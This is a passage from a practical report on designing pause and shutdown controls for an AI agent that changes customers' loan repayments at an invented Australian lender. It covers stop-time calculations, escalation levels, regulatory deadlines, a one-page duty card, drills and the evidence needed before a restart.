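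| Drill | Detection | Decision | Activation and spread | Stop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11:00 | 6 min | 2 min | 1 min | 9 min |
| Saturday, 15:00 | 14 min | 5 min | 1 min | 20 min |
| Thursday, 03:00 | 31 min | 22 min | 1 min | 54 min |

The switch worked equally well each time, so a technical test would have found nothing wrong. Refunds went out at two a minute, so the night shift let 108 through, compared with 18 on Tuesday morning. The long detection time suggests the alert doesn't reach the people on duty. The 22 minutes spent deciding suggest the clerk was looking for someone to ask, and the retailer can fix that by giving night staff clear authority to use the switch.

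Drills at awkward hours are especially useful. McCluskey's accident and the La Porte alarms both came before five in the morning, when fewer people may be about and the most experienced staff are likely to be asleep. The retailer should plan its response around its slowest drill, because planning around the average would leave it badly unprepared on those nights.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff will press the button in a real emergency. Staff who would fail to press it in one emergency out of five would still have a 33% chance of passing five drills in a row. The chance of passing every drill falls below 5% only after 14 drills. At one drill a month, that takes more than a year, and by then staff turnover or a new version of the agent may have made the early results out of date.

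None of the cases here tests whether drills shorten stop times, so the argument for them is indirect. Drills let people practice stopping the system, which they seldom have to do in real work, and the invented errors give an overseer something to find. Drills could also do harm if staff begin to assume that every strange refund is a test. To prevent that, staff should treat every strange refund as real, and the testers should reveal the drill as soon as it ends. A clerk who pauses the agent, mistakenly believing that a drill is under way, has still done the right thing.

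## A worked design: an AI agent that changes customers' loan repayments

Suppose an Australian lender uses an AI agent to handle hardship requests from customers who can't meet their loan repayments. The lender and its figures are invented, but the legal duties are real. The agent reads the request, agrees on a smaller repayment or a deferral with the customer, and enters the change in the loan system. It can grant relief for up to 90 days. Longer arrangements and all refusals go to the lender's hardship officers.

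On a busy day the agent makes 120 changes an hour. At that rate it would make about 240,000 in a working year. That is more than half the hardship requests that 30 large lenders together recorded in 2023, according to *Hardship, hard to get help* (2024), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates lenders. So the example represents a large lender at its busiest, perhaps in the week after a flood.

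One morning, an update makes the agent confuse monthly and fortnightly amounts. A customer agrees to pay $600 a month, and the agent enters $600 a fortnight, which is $1,300 a month. The fault affects 30% of changes.

### The cheapest minute to remove

Staff take 20 minutes to notice the fault and 10 to decide on a stop, which takes effect 1 minute later. Another 15 changes are in flight. At 2 changes a minute, the stop-time formula gives 31 × 2 + 15 = 77 affected changes, of which about 23 are wrong. If a committee takes three hours to decide, the fault affects 417 changes, of which 125 are wrong.

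For every minute staff take to stop the agent, it makes two more changes, 0.6 of them wrong on average, whether staff spend that minute noticing the fault or deciding what to do. Cutting a minute costs more at some stages than at others. The costs below are guesses, but their order is probably right for most organisations.

| Improvement | Minutes saved | Wrong changes avoided | Cost | Cost per minute saved |
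|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let any officer order a pause alone, and practise it | 8 | 4.8 | $4,000 | $500 |
| Software compares the agreed amount with the amount entered | 17 | 10.2 | $68,000 | $4,000 |
| Make the switch faster | 0.5 | 0.3 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Speeding up the decision is the cheapest first step. For a lender whose committee takes three hours to decide, the same $4,000 would save 178 minutes and prevent about 107 wrong repayment changes.

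The lender can also delay when a change takes effect, because a new repayment amount rarely matters before the next payment date. If the loan system holds every change for two hours, all 77 changes are still pending when staff stop the agent after 31 minutes. The hold would only partly make up for a slow committee, because 162 changes, about 49 of them wrong, would have taken effect by the time the committee acted.

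### What the law requires while the agent is off

Under Australia's National Credit Code, a customer can ask for hardship relief orally or in writing. A half-finished chat may therefore count as a request, and if it does, the lender's deadline to respond keeps running while the agent is off. ASIC's *FAQs* set out the main time limits.

| Situation | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The lender has enough information | Decide within 21 days of receiving the request |
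| The lender needs more information | Ask for it within 21 days |
| The customer supplies it | Decide within 21 days of receiving it |
| The customer supplies nothing | Decide within 28 days of asking |
| The lender agrees to relief for more than 90 days | Send written details within 30 days of the agreement |

A lender that refuses must give reasons and explain how to complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. In some cases, the lender can't begin enforcement until 14 days after a written refusal.

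Relief for 90 days or less needs no written notice under these rules, so an officer using the fallback can agree a short deferral by phone in a few minutes. The deferral should only be a stopgap, though. ASIC's *Hardship, not as hard to get help* (2025) reports complaints that some lenders offer three months' relief and then refer the customer to a debt helpline, whatever the customer's circumstances. The lender should keep the date of the original request in case the deferral doesn't resolve the request.

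Recent penalties suggest that losing requests is a bigger legal risk than getting some of them wrong. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (McEvoy, 2026), a court ordered the bank to pay $26 million for failing to answer 277 online requests for help in time or at all. Many were lost between computer systems. Westpac received 16 complaints over more than four years before a customer's phone call led it to the main fault. Its temporary manual fix then delayed some requests by 15 days, leaving only six of the 21 days allowed for a response. Westpac also recorded defaults against some customers who had asked for help and sent some of their debts to collectors.

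At National Australia Bank, staff wrongly used a "reject" button, and 345 customers got no reply to their hardship requests. The penalty was $15.5 million, according to ASIC's *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship*. That is about $45,000 per request, compared with about $94,000 for the previous penalty. Courts don't set penalties per request, but the figures show how expensive a careless fallback can be.

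### Four levels of stop

APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, expects them to define triggers for acting when AI doesn't work as expected. It also expects credible fallbacks where AI supports critical operations, and human involvement in high-risk decisions. It doesn't say what the triggers should be. For this lender, they might look like this:

| Level | Trigger | Holder | Reach | Safe state | Fallback |
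|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One request | A customer disputes the amount or mentions violence at home | Any employee, or the customer by asking for a person | One customer | No debit or debt collection until an officer has checked | An officer calls that day |
| 2. One kind of change | Staff have traced the fault to, say, fortnightly loans | Hardship manager | That kind of change | Requests wait with their original dates | Officers handle those loans |
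| 3. The agent | Two wrong amounts in an hour, an alert nobody answers for five minutes, or anything staff can't explain | Any officer on duty, or software | All the agent's changes and chats | Pending changes and affected debits on hold, every request saved | Officers, starting with payments due that day |
| 4. All repayment changes | Loan records are wrong and staff can't tell which | Operations manager and a second approver from the risk team | The agent, staff and other software | Records locked, debits on affected loans on hold | Phone line, a dated log and short deferrals |

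Officers who notice a fault should go straight to level 3. The manager can drop to level 2 once somebody understands the cause.

If a repayment is wrong, pausing payments until an officer has checked what the customer agreed is safer than restoring the old amount. The customer has just said they can't afford that amount, and taking it could empty their account. Most customers lose little from a debit that is a few days late, as long as the lender waives the extra interest and doesn't record a missed payment.

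Level 3 depends on having enough officers. Suppose 120 requests arrive an hour, eight hours a day, and one in 15 comes from somebody with a payment due that day. Ten officers are available, each handling four requests an hour. Two of them can deal with the urgent cases, but the rest of the queue grows quickly. If requests kept arriving at that rate, those received from the eighth working day onwards would miss the 21-day limit.

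A low threshold makes sense for level 3. If a needless pause costs $90 in staff time, each wrong change costs $200 to fix, and waiting allows another half-hour of errors, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about a 2.4% chance of a fault.

### Automatic limits

The loan system should enforce the limits. It can reject any change that raises a customer's monthly repayment, since hardship relief should never do that. This check would block the $1,300 entry for a customer who used to pay $1,000 a month, but would miss the same error for a customer who used to pay $2,000, because $1,300 is still a reduction.

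The loan system therefore also needs to compare each entry with a message the customer has confirmed, such as "$600 a month from 12 March". It blocks any entry that doesn't match, and a second mismatch within an hour pauses the agent. With this fault, the second mismatch would come after a little over three minutes on average. The check fails if the message contains the same mistake and the customer, who may be very stressed, confirms it without noticing.

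A cap of 50 changes in 15 minutes, where 30 is normal, would catch an agent stuck in a loop but not this mix-up.

The five-minute limit on unanswered alerts is much shorter than OpenAI's limit for its most severe monitoring alerts. Gulf News reports that the activity should pause unless OpenAI's staff establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false. At this lender, waiting half an hour would let through another 60 changes, 18 of them wrong.

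Checking changes before a stop is needed probably gives the most protection for the effort. After every update, an officer approves the first 20 changes before they take effect. If a fault affects 30% of changes, the chance that none of those 20 shows it is less than one in a thousand. At three minutes each, the checks take an hour, and they would almost certainly have prevented this incident.

### What happens when somebody presses pause

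The order is close to the one for the invoice agent, with extra steps to protect people who are short of money.

1. The loan system refuses new changes from the agent's account. If any still arrive, engineers revoke the agent's password.
2. The loan system holds the agent's pending changes.
3. The payment software removes affected customers from that day's direct debits.
4. The collections system suspends late fees, default notices, credit reports and debt collection for everyone with an open request.
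5. The chat software stops the agent's replies, shows a fixed message and passes each conversation to an officer.
6. Engineers save the faulty version and its logs before they repair anything.
7. Officers compare the loan system and the bank's records with what each customer agreed.

The third step covers customers with open requests and those whose repayments the agent has changed since the update. Of the 77 changed loans, about five would have a payment due that day. If the bank's cut-off has passed, the debit will go through, so staff should refund any excess the same day, along with any fee the customer's own bank charges.

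If each conversation lasts 12 minutes, about 24 customers are talking to the agent when it stops. The fixed message could tell them that the lender has received their request and recorded the date, that a person will call within an hour, and that they won't have to repeat themselves. It should not promise that a debit will be held until the payment software has confirmed the hold. With two officers on urgent payments, the other eight could call all 24 customers in about 45 minutes.

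The officer needs to see the whole conversation. McEvoy records that Westpac refused at least 61 requests for lack of information that the customers had already supplied. The officers' screen also shouldn't let anyone close a request until the customer has received a reply, which would prevent the mistake National Australia Bank made.

At the end of each day, a named person compares the number of requests received with the number answered or waiting. Westpac had a report that listed missing requests, but staff didn't pass those requests to the right teams.

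### Records for the regulator

According to ASIC's *Reportable situations for AFS and credit licensees*, lenders generally have 30 calendar days to report a breach that meets the legal test, counted from when they first know there are reasonable grounds to believe it has happened. An instrument from ASIC (2025) exempts some small breaches, but only if the breach affects no more than ten people, causes no more than $1,000 of loss in total, and is fixed within 60 days. Later refunds don't reduce the loss counted towards the $1,000 limit.

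With 23 wrong changes, the lender couldn't use the exemption, although lawyers would still have to decide whether the fault was a reportable breach. The exemption's limit of ten people gives a useful target. If staff stop the agent within nine minutes, the fault affects 33 changes, including the 15 already in progress, and about ten are wrong.

ASIC also lists what a report must contain if a lender files it through APRA. That list is a good basis for the incident file:

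- when the problem first and last occurred, and its root cause;
- any similar incidents, and the number of complaints;
- how many people it affected and how much money was involved;
- when and how the lender corrected it and compensated customers;
- what the lender has done to prevent a repeat.

The lender should also record the time of each alert, who ordered the pause and when, the time of the last change in the loan system, and the version of the agent. It should save these records before staff work out the compensation, because overwritten logs can't be recovered.

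The lender also has to be open about using the agent in the first place. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of automated decisions that could affect people's rights or interests, and the personal information used in them, according to OAIC's *Consultation on guidance for transparency in automated decision making*. (OAIC is Australia's privacy regulator.)

### The card for the person on duty

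The card fits on one page and hangs beside the screen. It assumes that the reader has never done this in earnest.

> **PAUSE THE HARDSHIP AGENT**
>
> **Press PAUSE if** a customer's repayment has gone up, two customers report the same mistake, or you see something you can't explain. You don't need to know the cause. You don't need permission. You won't be in trouble if you had a reason and it turns out to be a false alarm.
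>
> **Straight away:** Press PAUSE AGENT. Wait for "Command received".
>
> **Minute 1:** Look for "Agent stopped". If you don't see it, call the loan systems desk and say: "Block the hardship agent's account now."
>
> **Minute 2:** Open the loan system. Find the time of the agent's last change. If it is more than a minute after you pressed PAUSE, call the loan systems desk.
>
> **Minute 3:** Open DUE TODAY. Check that every debit on the list shows "On hold". If one doesn't, or it is after 4 p.m., call the payments desk.
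>
> **Minute 4:** Call the duty manager. Say when you pressed PAUSE, what you saw, and the time of the last change. No answer? Call the deputy.
>
> **Minute 5:** Call the first customer on DUE TODAY.
>
> **Do not** restart the agent, put old repayments back, or close a request without a reply.
>
> *Loan systems desk: ____ Payments desk: ____ Duty manager: ____ Deputy: ____*

The card covers only level 3. The officer checks the debits before calling the manager because the bank's cut-off may be minutes away.

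### A drill with pass marks

The automatic comparison would normally catch this fault before it reached the staff, so the testers have to switch the comparison off for their test accounts during the drill.

1. The week before, the testers and the head of hardship set up 20 invented customers, three of them with payments due on the day of the drill. Nobody else knows.
2. The drill begins on a Saturday afternoon. The test requests enter the queue, and six of the 20 come out with a monthly amount entered as fortnightly.
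3. Three minutes after the first wrong change, a tester phones the hardship line as a customer and says the repayment looks too high. Two minutes later, a second tester does the same.
4. Another tester stays in a chat with the agent to see what a customer sees when it stops.
5. If nobody has pressed PAUSE after 15 minutes, the testers end the exercise and record a failure.
6. The testers tell everyone it was a drill once they have taken the last measurement.

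| Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| From the first wrong change to the pause | 8 minutes |
| From the pause to the agent's last change in the loan system | 1 minute |
| Duty manager or deputy answers the phone | Within 5 minutes of the pause |
| Test debits on hold | All 3 |
| Test requests in the officers' queue, with their original dates | All 20 |
| An officer calls the tester who was in the chat | Within an hour |

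The first two marks add up to the nine-minute target. The drill should fail if even one request is lost, however fast the pause, because losing requests was the mistake that led to the court cases.

The drill actually pauses the agent, so it disrupts service to customers. Officers would have to take over about 20 requests for every ten minutes the agent stayed off. That disruption is acceptable for an occasional drill, but it is a good reason not to hold one in the week after a flood.

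### Evidence for a restart

The head of hardship decides when to restart the agent, after someone who didn't make the repair has checked the evidence. Engineers first run the saved faulty version on the 77 requests to show that it repeats the errors, and then show that the repaired version gets all 77 right. This is evidence that they have fixed the cause and not just the symptoms.

The repaired version then handles 300 other past requests for which officers have worked out the right answer. If it were wrong one time in a hundred, it would have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly. A run with no mistakes is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But at 120 changes an hour, even a 1% error rate would mean more than one wrong repayment an hour, so the automatic comparison has to stay on.

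Before the agent restarts, officers must also correct every wrong change and account for every request that arrived during the stop, and somebody must test the pause button on the new version. The agent then restarts at 12 changes an hour, with an officer approving the first 20. If even one amount is wrong, the officers take over the work again.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the agent screened job applicants instead of changing loans, the speed of the button would hardly matter, because the employer might find the fault only in its weekly check. By then, at 120 an hour for 40 hours, the agent would have made 4,800 decisions, 1,440 of them wrong at the same error rate. The employer should hold all rejections until the weekly check is done, though applicants would wait a few more days. The urgent list would show vacancies about to be filled instead of payments due that day.

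For a clinical tool that adjusts patients' medication, a two-hour hold could be dangerous because a patient may need the new dose immediately. A pause should leave the last doctor-approved dose in force, as with the insulin pump, although the lender couldn't safely return to the old repayment. A clinician must then review each patient promptly, since the old dose may no longer be right. Because errors are so serious here, it would be better for a clinician to approve every change. At two minutes each, 120 changes an hour would fully occupy four clinicians, and a hospital that can't spare them shouldn't run the tool at that rate.

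If the lender has no night staff, nobody will be there to respond to an alarm. At the same rate, a fault that went unnoticed from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. would affect 1,215 changes, about 365 of them wrong. The lender should let the agent take requests overnight but hold its changes until an officer arrives and checks the first 20. This wait is short compared with the 21-day limit. If a customer who has asked for help has a debit due before that check, software can hold it automatically.

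A small lender that buys the agent from a vendor may not be able to see the logs or choose when updates arrive. Its most dependable way to stop the agent is to block the vendor's account in its own loan system, and it should test the block without the vendor's help. The contract should entitle the lender to notice of updates, access to logs and a contact who answers at any hour. Small firms may find these terms hard to get. APRA found that even large financial firms' contracts often lacked specific terms on model updates and incident notification, and that few firms had tested a plan for replacing a critical AI provider. The Credit Code's deadlines bind the lender even when the vendor's software is at fault.

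But a small lender might receive only ten requests a day. An employee could check and approve every change in half an hour, so the agent would never need the ability to alter a loan itself. The lender would still need a way to answer customers when the agent was down, but it would not need most of the controls described here.
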